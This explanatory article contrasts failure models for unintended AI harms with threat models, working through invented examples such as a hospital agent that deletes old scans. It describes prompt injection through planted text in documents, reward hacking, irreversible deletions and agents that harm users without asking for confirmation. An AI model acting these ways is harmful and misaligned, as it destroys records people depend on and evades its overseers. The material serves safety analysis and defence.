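# Failure models for unintentional AI harms: design goals, knowledge gaps and unintended effects

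## What a failure model is and where the idea comes from

A failure model is a written account of how an AI system could cause harm that nobody intended. It has three parts. The design goals state what the designers want the system to achieve, for whom and under which conditions. The knowledge gaps are safety-relevant facts about the system, its users or its surroundings that the designers did not know or got wrong. The unintended effects are results of building or using the system that the designers did not aim for.

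Suppose a company builds a navigation app to get drivers home sooner. The software follows an objective, meaning the measurable quantity it actually works on, and here that quantity is minutes of driving. The designers do not know that the fastest back street in one suburb runs past a school gate. At three in the afternoon the app routes hundreds of cars down it. Nobody attacked the app, no part of it broke, and the drivers do get home sooner. A failure model would set down the goal, the missing fact and the traffic at the gate, and a reader could then see several places to intervene. (A threat model would describe a person who might attack or misuse the app.)

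### An unsettled term

"Failure model" has no standard definition in AI. In distributed computing, it is an established term for the kinds of fault that a protocol (a set of rules by which computers cooperate over a network) must tolerate. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation to evaluate fairness on HyperLedger Fabric* (2024) describes the milder kinds. In a crash failure, a process stops early; in an omission failure, it never delivers some message; and in a performance failure, it delivers a message late. A process with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to its neighbours. If *n* is the number of processes and *f* the number of faulty ones, a protocol needs *n* > 2*f* to survive crashes and *n* > 3*f* to survive Byzantine faults, according to *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Causal Ordering* (2026). Tolerating one faulty process therefore takes at least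 three processes in the crash case and four in the Byzantine case. These failure models are assumptions about components and don't cover design goals or harm to people.

Writers on AI safety forums often make the opposite confusion and say "threat model" when they mean any account of how a risk plays out, including accidents. LessWrong defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk unfolds, and the story need not contain an attacker. The definition draws on the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* splits a threat model into a development model (how people come to build a very powerful AI system) and a risk model (how that system then leads to catastrophe). A 2026 forum post, *Evolution of my AI safety threat models*, lists AI systems with the wrong goals, cyberattacks and bioweapons together as threat models. Academic papers also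 use the term this broadly. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes an adversarial threat model for security and a non-adversarial one for safety.

Chin (2025) reports in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the term "risk modeling" instead of "threat modeling" because the latter already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin agrees with the choice, since a threat model implies a threat actor and some AI risks have none.

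Risk modelling is the established practice closest to a failure model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines it as scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which puts a likelihood and a size on them. A failure model applies scenario building to unintended harm and adds a statement of what the designers wanted and what they did not know. Chin finds no universally accepted definition of risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the practice to five research traditions, including safety engineering and cybersecurity, and concludes that none of them is sufficient on its own for advanced AI.

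### Words from safety engineering

Khlaaf (2023) complains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the terms have distinct meanings in the fields they come from. An electric kettle with a sensor that cuts the power at 100 °C can illustrate the differences. Its designer assumed that water boils at that temperature everywhere. In La Paz, some 3,600 metres above sea level, water boils below 90 °C, so it never reaches the cut-off temperature and the kettle boils dry.

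| Term | Meaning | The kettle in La Paz |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A human action, or a wrong state of the system, that produces an incorrect result | The designer assumes a boiling point of 100 °C |
| Fault | The form an error takes inside the system | The cut-off value in the controller |
| Failure | A system's inability to do its required job within specified limits | The kettle does not switch off when the water boils |
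| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | An empty, overheating kettle on a kitchen counter |
| Harm | Injury to people, or damage to property or the environment | A burned hand, a kitchen fire |
| Risk | The probability of the harm combined with its severity | How often such fires start, and how bad they are |

The meanings of error, fault, failure and hazard follow Khlaaf, and those of harm and risk follow ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards. The guide breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the kettle, these would be how many households in high-altitude towns own one, how often it boils dry, and whether anybody is in the kitchen to unplug it.

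Usage varies, and two of the terms can swap meanings. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, and an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Under these definitions, the wrong cut-off value is a fault that lies dormant at sea level and produces an error only in the mountains. Anyone who writes a failure model should say which convention it follows.

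In the same taxonomy, a system can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification described the job badly. This distinction matters more for AI than the order of the words. The kettle fails in the second way, since it meets its specification exactly. Its failure is also systematic, because every kettle of that model will do the same in every town at that altitude, and fitting a new sensor won't change this. Khlaaf argues that software fails systematically too, so she rejects methods that measure AI safety by counting random breakdowns of parts.

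A system can also cause harm without failing. Even at sea level, where the kettle switches off on time, a child can pull the cord and get scalded. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) points to an international standard, ISO 21448, written for such cases, where the danger lies in a product's limited performance or in foreseeable misuse. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe once it does what they meant it to do. In her example, a self-driving car has a system requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn. Engineers might derive from it a safety requirement that forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if another road user would then have to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement and still cause a crash. The name "failure model" is therefore a little too narrow, since the model must also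 cover systems that do their job, as the navigation app does.

### Accidents in machine learning, 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, gave lasting form to the idea that AI needs its own account of unintended harm. It describes an accident as a case where a human designer had a certain task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built and deployed for that task produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorts accidents by where in the process things went wrong and illustrates them with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

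The designer may have written down the wrong objective, in which case harm follows even if the robot learns perfectly from unlimited data. If the objective counts only dirt, the robot will knock over a vase when that saves it a second. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the office also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every object worth sparing. The paper discusses general penalties for changing the surroundings and the difficulty of defining them. A wrong objective can also lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the objective in a way that defeats the design goal. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its vision or cover the mess with something opaque.

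In another case, the designer knows how to judge the robot's conduct correctly but can't do so often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers but put aside a stray mobile phone. It could settle each case by asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything, but they would soon tire of being asked. So the robot has to extrapolate from a few answers, and it may do so badly.

In the remaining case, the objective is right but the learning goes wrong because the training data were insufficient or poorly chosen, or the model could not represent what it needed to. A robot experimenting with ways to mop might put a wet mop into a socket. A robot that learned its habits in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. The office robot's problem is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use.

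To apply the scheme to a harm, an analyst can ask whether the system would still have caused it after perfect learning. If so, the objective is at fault. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which still uses these categories, cautions that a trained system need not maximise the criterion its developers trained it on. An analyst therefore has to trace an observed failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or their interaction, rather than blame the objective by default.

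The 2016 definition already contains all three parts of a failure model. The design goal is the task that the designer had in mind, and the phrase "had in mind" distinguishes it from the objective that the designer wrote down. The unintended effects are the harmful results. The knowledge gap is only implicit, in the word "unexpected", but the robot examples show it. The designers did not foresee the vase, or had not decided what the robot should do with most of the objects lying around, or did not know that the robot would one day work in a factory.

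"Unexpected" is also the weakest word in the definition. In 1995 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defined an accident as undesired and unplanned, but not necessarily unexpected. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes her and distinguishes accidental failures, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from negligent ones, which somebody could have foreseen but nobody did. The overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine count as negligent under this scheme. A forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable. One reply argues that industrial accidents usually are obvious risks that nobody mitigated. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects how people should fill in the knowledge gaps in a failure model. A model that doesn't separate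 what the designers did not know from what they could not have known will excuse designers for failures they could have foreseen.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a more basic criticism of this line of work's scope. It argues that the work concentrates on the AI's internal technical components, such as the reward function and the data, whereas Leveson's first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The criticism is fair when applied to the cleaning robot example, which includes a robot, a reward and a room, but no manager who decides to send the robot to the factory.

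### A catalogue of failures, 2019

Three years later, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, covered both attacks and accidents. It lists 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary subverts the system, and 6 unintentional ones, in which the system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe result. The intentional failures include adding noise to an X-ray so that a normal scan reads as abnormal, stealing a model by querying it, and tampering with models that others will download. In one poisoning experiment, researchers corrupted 8% of the training data for a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, which changed the dose by 75% for half of the patients.

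The unintentional list takes reward hacking, side effects and distribution shift from the earlier literature. It adds ordinary inputs that a system gets wrong, common corruptions such as fog or a tilted image, and incomplete testing under realistic conditions. The entry on incomplete testing includes a borrowed remark that designers who worry about an attacker altering a stop sign may forget that the wind can knock one down.

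The catalogue treats intentional and unintentional failures differently. For each intentional failure, it is meant to record what the attack compromises (confidentiality, integrity or availability), how much the attacker must know about the model, and whether the attacker breaks any rule of access. Seven of the 11 attacks involve no such breach. Each of the six unintentional failures has a description and a scenario, and all six are listed as compromising "safety of the system". The catalogue has no field for what the designers wanted or believed. In one scenario, researchers trained two agents in a simulation to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When the researchers moved the lava slightly, the agents no longer avoided it. A designer releasing such an agent would need to record that it had learned to avoid the lava in only one position, but the catalogue has no place for that information.

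The practical results were also uneven. Microsoft changed its development process so that engineers building machine learning systems have a threat model to work through before deployment, but the document describes no equivalent for unintentional failures.

The line between intentional and unintentional failures is not always clear. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify this as a poisoning attack, which is an intentional failure, while Scott and Yampolskiy classify it as accidental. Both classifications are defensible, because the users meant to corrupt the bot and Microsoft did not.

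Later taxonomies also separate intentional from unintentional harm, but they draw the boundary in different places. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds failures of human oversight to the unintentional side. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies harms involving agents, AI systems that take actions over many steps, by the intent of the person operating the agent. It therefore counts prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads, as a source of unintentional harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses the user's intentions instead and includes only cases without adversarial manipulation, so it excludes prompt injection. Anyone who describes a harm as unintended in a failure model should therefore specify whose intentions they mean.

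## How a failure model differs from a threat model

*SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI models that process text, images and sound together, classifies threats by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A failure model replaces these three parts of a threat model with the designers' goals, gaps in the designers' knowledge, and the effects of ordinary use.

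### One agent, two models

In an invented example, a hospital group has an AI agent delete old files to reduce spending on storage. The design goal is to cut this cost without losing any record that a patient's care will depend on. The objective is to free as much space as possible by deleting files that nobody has opened for 24 months. The designers assume that nobody will need these files. They don't know that children's scans can go unopened for years until a doctor needs them, for instance to compare a teenager's spine with its shape at age six. The agent deletes the scans, the storage bill falls, and nobody notices the loss until a doctor asks for one.

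A threat model of the same agent starts with an outsider who wants the hospitals to lose records, perhaps to extort money from them. The outsider has no login but can send documents, such as a referral letter, which staff file in the archive. The agent reads files to identify them, and it may mistake text in a file for an instruction. So the outsider plants text in a letter to make the agent delete records that it should keep.

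| | Threat model | Failure model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The attacker's: make the hospitals lose records | The designers': cut storage costs without losing records needed for care |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows: the agent reads a file before deciding what to do with it | What the designers don't know: doctors need children's scans years after anyone last opened them |
| Source of harm | The attacker's capabilities: getting a document into the archive | Ordinary use: the agent applies the 24-month rule |
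| What needs protection | The agent and its data, from outsiders | Patients, from the agent |
| After a repair | The attacker looks for another way in | The cause does not react |

In a threat model, an analyst can start from the attacker's goal, because that goal is the harm. If the outsider wants records to be lost, the analyst can work backwards through every way of losing them. In a failure model, the designers' goal doesn't identify the harm. A goal such as "cut storage costs" doesn't indicate that children's scans could be lost, so the analyst has to look for what the goal, the objective and the designers' assumptions leave out.

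Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe a security problem as an asset, an adversary who wants to damage or steal it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. They suggest that in accidents, complexity, uncertainty or incomplete understanding often takes the adversary's place. The comparison is limited because only an adversary can choose when to attack and whom to target.

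Knowledge is much harder to specify in a failure model than in a threat model, where security engineers can assume that the attacker knows the system. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this assumption to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that an enemy should be able to steal a military cipher system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later turned this into the maxim "The enemy knows the system being used". The hospital group's analyst can assume that the outsider knows the 24-month rule and everything else about the agent, and check whether the defences still hold. Assuming that the designers know nothing would be equally pessimistic, but it would not reveal the fact about children's scans, which somebody has to find out, perhaps by talking to a children's radiologist.

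A failure model can state what it does not cover, as threat models do in security. According to Hall and colleagues, a threat model sets out which guarantees a system gives, against which threats and under which conditions, and what the system does not protect against. They want AI developers to describe these exclusions precisely enough that anyone who thinks of a new danger can check whether the model covers it. The hospital group's failure model might exclude files from the research department. A researcher who read this would know that nobody had checked whether the agent was safe to use with those files.

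### Average rates and worst cases

Sending messages over a noisy line involves a simple version of the same difference. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver recalculates it to see whether noise has changed anything. A randomly garbled message will pass a 32-bit checksum about once in 4 billion times. But someone who alters the message on purpose can pass every time, because anyone can calculate a new checksum for the altered text. Lin and colleagues use checksums as an example and note that deliberate changes call for a different tool, a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key.

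For the hospital group's agent, let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the agent handles file *x* wrongly and 0 if it handles it correctly. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that *x* is the next file in ordinary use. The accident rate is then an average over all ordinary files:

*R* = Σ *p*(*x*) · *f*(*x*)

For an attack, what counts is whether any input within the attacker's reach makes the agent fail:

*W* = max *f*(*x*), taken over every *x* that the attacker can bring about

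*R* can take any value between 0 and 1, but *W* is either 0 or 1. Suppose that children's scans make up 0.05% of the files, and that the agent wrongly deletes all of them but makes no other mistakes. Then *R* = 0.0005, so ordinary use goes wrong 1 time in 2,000. An attacker who knows about the category can plant text that sends the agent to the children's archive, where the agent's own rule leads it to delete the scans. This attack succeeds every time, so *W* = 1.

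In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a failure that happens by accident once in a million times becomes certain when an attacker controls the conditions that lead to it. They connect the two ways of reasoning to two ways of training a model. In both, developers adjust the model's internal settings, θ, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the output is from what they intended.

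- Against accidents, they choose θ to minimise the average loss over a fixed collection of examples: min over θ of average over *x* of loss(θ, *x*).
- Against attacks, they choose θ to minimise the largest loss that an adversary can cause by altering an input by some δ: min over θ of max over δ of loss(θ, *x* + δ). This is a minimax problem.

Failure models and threat models also differ in how people judge the results. Researchers usually stop trusting a defence as soon as one attack gets past it, whereas one more accident only leads them to revise their estimate of the risk.

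Testers who draw files at random from the agent's ordinary work meet each kind of file about as often as the agent does, so the share of failures in their sample estimates *R*, the accident rate. A sample with no failures doesn't determine *W*, because it may contain no children's scans, and an attacker needs only one failing category. Planted text never occurs in ordinary use, so its *p*(*x*) is zero and random draws will never include it. If testers do find a failure, then *W* = 1, provided an attacker could produce the same input. To find other failures, testers have to search for them deliberately, as an attacker would.

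A worst-case guarantee covers accidents if it holds for every ordinary input. If *W* = 0 over a set that includes all ordinary files, then *R* = 0 as well. The hospital group could get such a guarantee by letting the agent move files to cheaper storage but never delete them, so that no record would disappear whatever the agent read or misunderstood.

*AgentCrypt* (2025) applies this reasoning to agents that handle confidential data. It treats the agent as a "semi-malicious" adversary, which must follow the prescribed procedure but may choose the random numbers that influence its output. Safeguards that hold under this assumption also hold when harmful numbers come up by chance. *AgentCrypt* argues that benchmark averages are not enough for healthcare or finance. A worst-case guarantee usually limits what the agent can do. In the hospitals' case, moving files saves less money than deleting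 them.

An average failure rate can mislead even when failures are accidental. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that excellent average performance can hide rare but severe failures, and notes that nuclear regulators require several layers of defence instead of judging a plant by its expected outcome. The hospitals' rate of 1 in 2,000 averages 100% for children's scans and 0% for all other files. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security in AI agents, describes training methods that aim at good performance for the worst-served group. Judged by its performance for that group, the agent fails completely, with no attacker involved. But the designers could not have calculated a separate rate for children's scans, because they had not thought of them as a group.

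Microsoft points out in its 2026 guidance on threat modelling for AI that a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a system used worldwide. It therefore advises teams to set priorities by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

### Repairs and reactions

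Suppose the hospital group learns about the scans and exempts them from deletion. The accident rate falls and stays low until something else changes, such as a merger that brings in unfamiliar kinds of files. Such changes can cause new accidents without anyone targeting the agent's weak points, whereas an outsider targets them deliberately. If the hospitals block one wording of the planted text, the outsider tries another, and if they screen letters, the outsider looks for another kind of document. A repair can even help the outsider, because fixing one flaw may open another, as Lin and colleagues warn.

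For this reason, past incidents are a better guide to accidents than to attacks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of software security risks, updated its list for applications built on language models in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that security practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, although it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks reach a public database. This explanation is hard to test, because the count would also be low if the danger were small. Still, a low count of past attacks doesn't show whether a determined attacker could succeed tomorrow. Misinformation, which can occur without an attacker, is among the top risks by number of incidents.

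People may discard useful safeguards if they judge them by the wrong standard. Qi and colleagues observe that critics dismiss safety measures in language models because attackers get around them, even though those measures reduce accidental harm. They cite an earlier finding that a defence attackers had beaten still made an image classifier more robust to ordinary distortions. Similarly, an outsider might find a way around the exemption for children's scans, but the exemption would still protect thousands of scans from the 24-month rule.

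### Unaware users, malicious users and planted text

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested accidents and attacks on the same systems. They let coding agents, which write and run their own programs, control a simulated robot arm in 36 tasks. In some tasks, a user makes a legitimate request without realising that it is dangerous in that setting, such as asking the agent to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. In others, a malicious user openly asks for something harmful, such as a prohibited slogan. In the rest, the user and the request are harmless, but an outsider has planted instructions in an email, a software update or other material that the agent has to read. Sun and Zhang call all three "threat models", although the tasks with an unaware user involve no attacker.

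They counted how often each agent reached an unsafe state:

| Model | Unaware user | Malicious user | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, low reasoning effort | 71% | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-6-Astra, medium effort | 76% | 63% | 82% |
| GPT-6-Astra, high effort | 94% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 82% | 71% | 82% |

The percentages correspond to 17 tasks with an unaware user, 11 with planted instructions and 7 or 8 with a malicious user. One task therefore changes a percentage by 6 to 14 points, so small differences between models mean little. The overall level of harm is still clear enough, since the agents caused harm in at least 12 of the 17 tasks without an attacker.

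None of the agents refused a task or asked the user for confirmation. Tasks ended safely only when the agent tried to carry them out and failed. Because of such failures, five of the 17 unaware users were unharmed when GPT-6-Astra ran at low effort, and only one was unharmed at high effort. A developer would be wrong to treat those five cases as evidence of caution, because a more capable model would complete the tasks and harm the users.

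Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks on a real robot arm, once each, and the harm occurred in all five. In one, the agent rubbed a wet tissue over a bare memory module clearly visible to its camera. These trials show that such harm can happen on real hardware, but one trial per task is too few to estimate how often.

The simulated figures for unaware users measure how often an agent fails when a hazard is already present, so they are not accident rates either. The researchers wrote the tasks by hand and paired requests that are safe in most places with scenes that make them dangerous. The accident rate would be the failure rate multiplied by how often people make such requests in such scenes. If that happened once in 1,000 requests, a failure rate of 94% would mean about one accident in 1,060 requests.

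The figures for planted instructions have a different limitation. Sun and Zhang define this attack as using the text most likely to succeed, but they wrote the text for each task themselves. A persistent attacker who tried many versions could therefore do better than the 82% to 91% they measured.

Software agents that don't control a robot have similar problems. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested agents on tasks with no attacker, where harm could come only from the model's own mistakes, such as inventing facts or trying too hard to please. Leading models of the time failed in 20% to 31% of cases, and a filter for hostile input would have prevented none of these failures. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how small deviations build up over a long task, as an agent repeats an action or misreads a tool's feedback. It concludes that input filters and stronger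 prompts aren't enough, and that developers also need to change the agent's architecture and runtime controls.

### Should one process cover both?

One could treat safety and security as separate fields, since accidents and attacks call for different evidence and often different defences. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two by the origin of the risk, defining AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks. A self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to hackers, and a medical system can keep its data secure but give biased advice. They expect a clear boundary to help researchers choose methods, funders allocate money and legislators write rules that fit the risk.

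They also describe considerable overlap between safety and security. A security breach can cause a safety failure, as when a hijacked car crashes, and a safety flaw such as a predictable bias can become a security risk if an attacker exploits it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* adopts their definitions but organises its material by shared defences. It groups safety with robustness, and it groups security with privacy because both rely on access rules, encryption and monitoring. This grouping is reasonable for anyone planning repairs, and it suggests that sorting risks by origin is only one useful approach.

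Qi and colleagues want organisations to manage safety and security risks together while keeping them distinct. Their best evidence comes from American medical devices. Manufacturers already had to follow a risk management framework for safety, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law requiring it in 2022. In AI, they count 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in one 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models. The medical case shows that a safety process doesn't cover attacks by itself. That supports naming both safety and security in the rules, though it doesn't show that a joint process would do better.

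The same paper gives a legal reason for keeping the distinction. In the United States, a company that released a model with no safeguards might be liable for the resulting harm, but if users had bypassed good safeguards, a court might find that the company had not caused the harm. A company therefore has a motive to describe an accident as an attack, and an investigator should ask for evidence of an attacker.

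Khlaaf focuses more on technique. She argues that threat modelling, which protects a system from its surroundings, is poorly suited to measuring the harm an AI system does to them. She particularly criticises schemes that score vulnerabilities by severity and likelihood, because the scores are subjective and the schemes don't examine the design as a whole. She proposes putting threat modelling inside a broader safety assessment and treating a threat as one kind of hazard. The hospital group would then list "records needed for care disappear" as a hazard, with the 24-month rule and the planted text as two of its causes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly lists adversarial conditions among the causes of failure, alongside data, tools and human processes.

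Khlaaf's distinction also affects how to read test reports. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers often use the term for probing a model until it produces harmful output. Khlaaf would call this boundary or stress testing, so a "red team" report may well contain evidence for a failure model.

Microsoft instead brings accidents into threat modelling. In its guidance, it tells teams to consider users who overestimate the system, apply its output in contexts it wasn't designed for, or accept errors because the design makes them hard to spot. This is practical, since many companies already have a threat-modelling process and few have one for failure models. But all three patterns concern users, and in the hospitals the mistake was in the rule. Microsoft also asks teams to list what they want to protect and to study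 how the system really operates, which might have led someone to the scans. The guidance's questions about assumptions, though, are mainly about trust in outside data and don't cover the designers' own mistakes.

NIST, a US government agency, takes a similar approach in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The document counts models that nobody has tampered with among the security risks if their behaviour threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Reward hacking is one of its examples. The lost scans would qualify because the records are no longer available. The navigation app that sends traffic past a school gate would not, because all its data remain confidential, correct and available. A process built on these three properties will miss harms that occur outside the information system, such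 as the extra traffic at the school.

Lists that combine attacks and accidents also tend to cover accidents less thoroughly. Chin lists six kinds of measure against intentional risks, including customer checks and stronger model security, but only two against unintentional ones. These are better accountability and analysis of an incident's causes, which can only begin after the incident. The 2019 Microsoft and Harvard catalogue had the same imbalance. Sun and colleagues argue that safety and security form a continuum because intent is too unclear to separate them, but all 73 entries in their classification are attacks.

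On balance, Khlaaf's arrangement suits the hospitals best. They need two models because a random sample of files can support an estimate for the failure model but is of little use for the threat model. They also need a single list of hazards, or the records team and the security team may each assume the other is looking after the scans.

### Hard cases

A well-meaning user may ask for something dangerous without knowing it. For example, a ward manager might tell the agent to delete everything in the imaging folder that nobody has opened for two years, and a malicious employee could send the same request word for word. If safety and security were separate fields, the first request would belong to one and the second to the other. But the agent can't tell the requests apart, and it should respond to both by pointing out what would be lost and waiting for confirmation. Intent matters when the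 hospital group makes its estimates. It wants to know how often managers make such requests and how often the agent obeys them, whereas for saboteurs it wants to know whether any such request can succeed. Qi and colleagues mention people who fall between the two, such as users who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun.

A negligent deployer is harder to classify. Another hospital group might buy the agent, ignore a warning to exempt children's scans, and lose those scans. *Who Owns This Agent?* calls harm unintentional whenever the operator did not seek it, however severe the harm is and whether or not the operator is responsible. In one of its examples, a company deploys an agent to keep customers from cancelling, and the agent discovers that guilt-inducing messages work and ends up harassing people. The negligent hospitals are benign operators by this definition. But intent is a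 matter of degree, as the CSET study notes, and a failure model that records only "unintended" would understate the hospitals' responsibility, so it should also record that they had received the warning.

The paper has a technical reason for sorting operators by intent. Its method for tracing a harmful agent to the customer account behind it depends on whether the operator is trying to avoid detection. If the operator isn't hiding, an investigator can place a distinctive string, such as an unusual reference code, in material that the agent will read, and the company that hosts the AI model can then search its logs for the string. An operator who wants to avoid detection can filter or rewrite incoming text, so in such cases the investigator instead uses features that the agent needs for its task and can't discard without performing worse.

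People can work against a safeguard without wanting to do harm. If the agent asked for approval before each deletion, busy hospital staff might write a script that approved everything, adapting to the safeguard much as an attacker does. Reward hacking can defeat a safeguard in a similar way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent from accidents and misuse, and such systems might get around a repair too. Anyone building a failure model should therefore ask whether the people or AI systems that cause a failure will adapt to the repair. If they will, the average failure rate from past use is a poor guide to future failures.

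A single defect can also both cause accidents and make attacks possible. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes AI applications that have more functions, permissions or autonomy than their job requires. OWASP defines the problem by the damage such an application can do, regardless of the cause, which may be a fact the model invented or an instruction an attacker planted. One example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners moved excessive agency from sixth to third place in the 2026 list.

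The hospital group's agent has this defect because it can permanently delete any file. An exemption for children's scans would prevent the accident but leave other records open to attack. A filter for planted instructions would hinder the outsider but wouldn't prevent the accidental deletion of the scans. OWASP recommends granting only the permissions that the task requires, having a person approve high-impact actions, and enforcing permissions in the storage system rather than relying on the model. Blocking every permanent deletion in the storage system would solve both problems.

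Weaker versions of these measures don't protect equally against both. A person who approves deletions would probably stop the agent from wiping a whole ward's current records, but would approve deleting the scans if they also believed that unopened files are unneeded. A recycle bin that keeps files for 30 days would help after an attack that staff noticed within the month, but it would not save the scans, because nobody would look for them until years later.

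## Writing down what the system is for

A failure model starts with a short statement of what the system is for. Its author writes down the purpose, the users, the people whom the system affects although they don't use it, the operating conditions (the users, inputs and surroundings for which the designers built the system) and the outcomes that must never happen. For the hospital group's agent, which deletes old files, the statement could look like this:

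| Entry | The hospital group's agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Spend less on storage without losing any record that a patient's care will depend on |
| Users | The records staff who set the deletion rule and read the agent's reports |
| Affected people who don't use it | Patients, including children who will be teenagers when a doctor needs their scans, and the doctors who treat them |
| Operating conditions | Clinical files from the group's own hospitals; no research files |
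| Must never happen | The agent destroys the only copy of a record that a patient's care may depend on |

Authors do best to write this before looking at the objective, because otherwise they tend to describe the purpose as whatever the system already measures. Patients are easy to leave out because they never log in to the archive. The entry on what must never happen has to be specific enough for a tester to recognise a violation, and "Never harm patients" is too vague for that.

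Next, the author sets the objective beside the design goal and goes through the goal phrase by phrase, asking which part of the objective measures each phrase. The agent's objective is to free as much space as possible by deleting files that nobody has opened for 24 months. It differs from the goal in at least four ways:

- The goal is to save money, but the objective counts only deletions. Moving files to cheaper storage would save money too.
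- The goal protects records that somebody will need in future, whereas the objective looks at whether anybody opened them in the past.
- The goal forbids losses, but the objective has no term for them. Deleting an irreplaceable scan counts for as much as deleting a duplicate of the same size.
- The objective favours large files, which the goal doesn't mention. Scans are much larger than letters, so the agent will delete scans first.

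A designer who noticed that scans would go first would have had a reason to ask a radiologist who still needs old ones.

### Assumptions, behaviour and requirements

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system has to do before others build it, have a formula for this kind of reasoning:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

*D* stands for the assumptions about the world, *S* for the system's behaviour and *R* for the requirements. The sign ⊨ means that *R* holds whenever *D* and *S* both hold. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the underlying framework in 1997. In Zave's summary, the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

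For the hospital group's agent, *D* is that nobody will need a file that has gone unopened for 24 months. *S* is that the agent deletes those files and no others. *R* is that no record needed for care disappears. *R* follows from *D* and *S*, and the agent does exactly what *S* describes, but children still lose their scans because *D* is false.

After a failure, an analyst can therefore check whether every assumption in *D* held and whether the system behaved as *S* describes. If the agent had deleted a file that somebody opened last week, it would have failed to meet *S*. If *D* and *S* both held and *R* still failed, the reasoning was incomplete, and the analyst has to find a missing assumption or require more of the system. The requirement itself can also be wrong. Suppose a patient sues over an old operation and finds that the agent has deleted the file she needs as evidence. Her care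 didn't depend on the file, so the agent harmed her even though it met *R*.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) turns the formula into a procedure called REAL, for systems that learn from data. Developers search for situations in which the system violates a requirement, group the failures by cause, and then change *S*, *R* or *D* and test again. Only failures within the operating conditions count against the system. The procedure suits these systems because nobody writes *S* down in full when a model learns its behaviour from examples.

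They tried REAL on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and an automatic brake. A search program varied the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, and the weather, favouring scenes that ended in a collision or in late or needless braking. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brake. Bennaceur and colleagues then compared several repairs:

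| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detector | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
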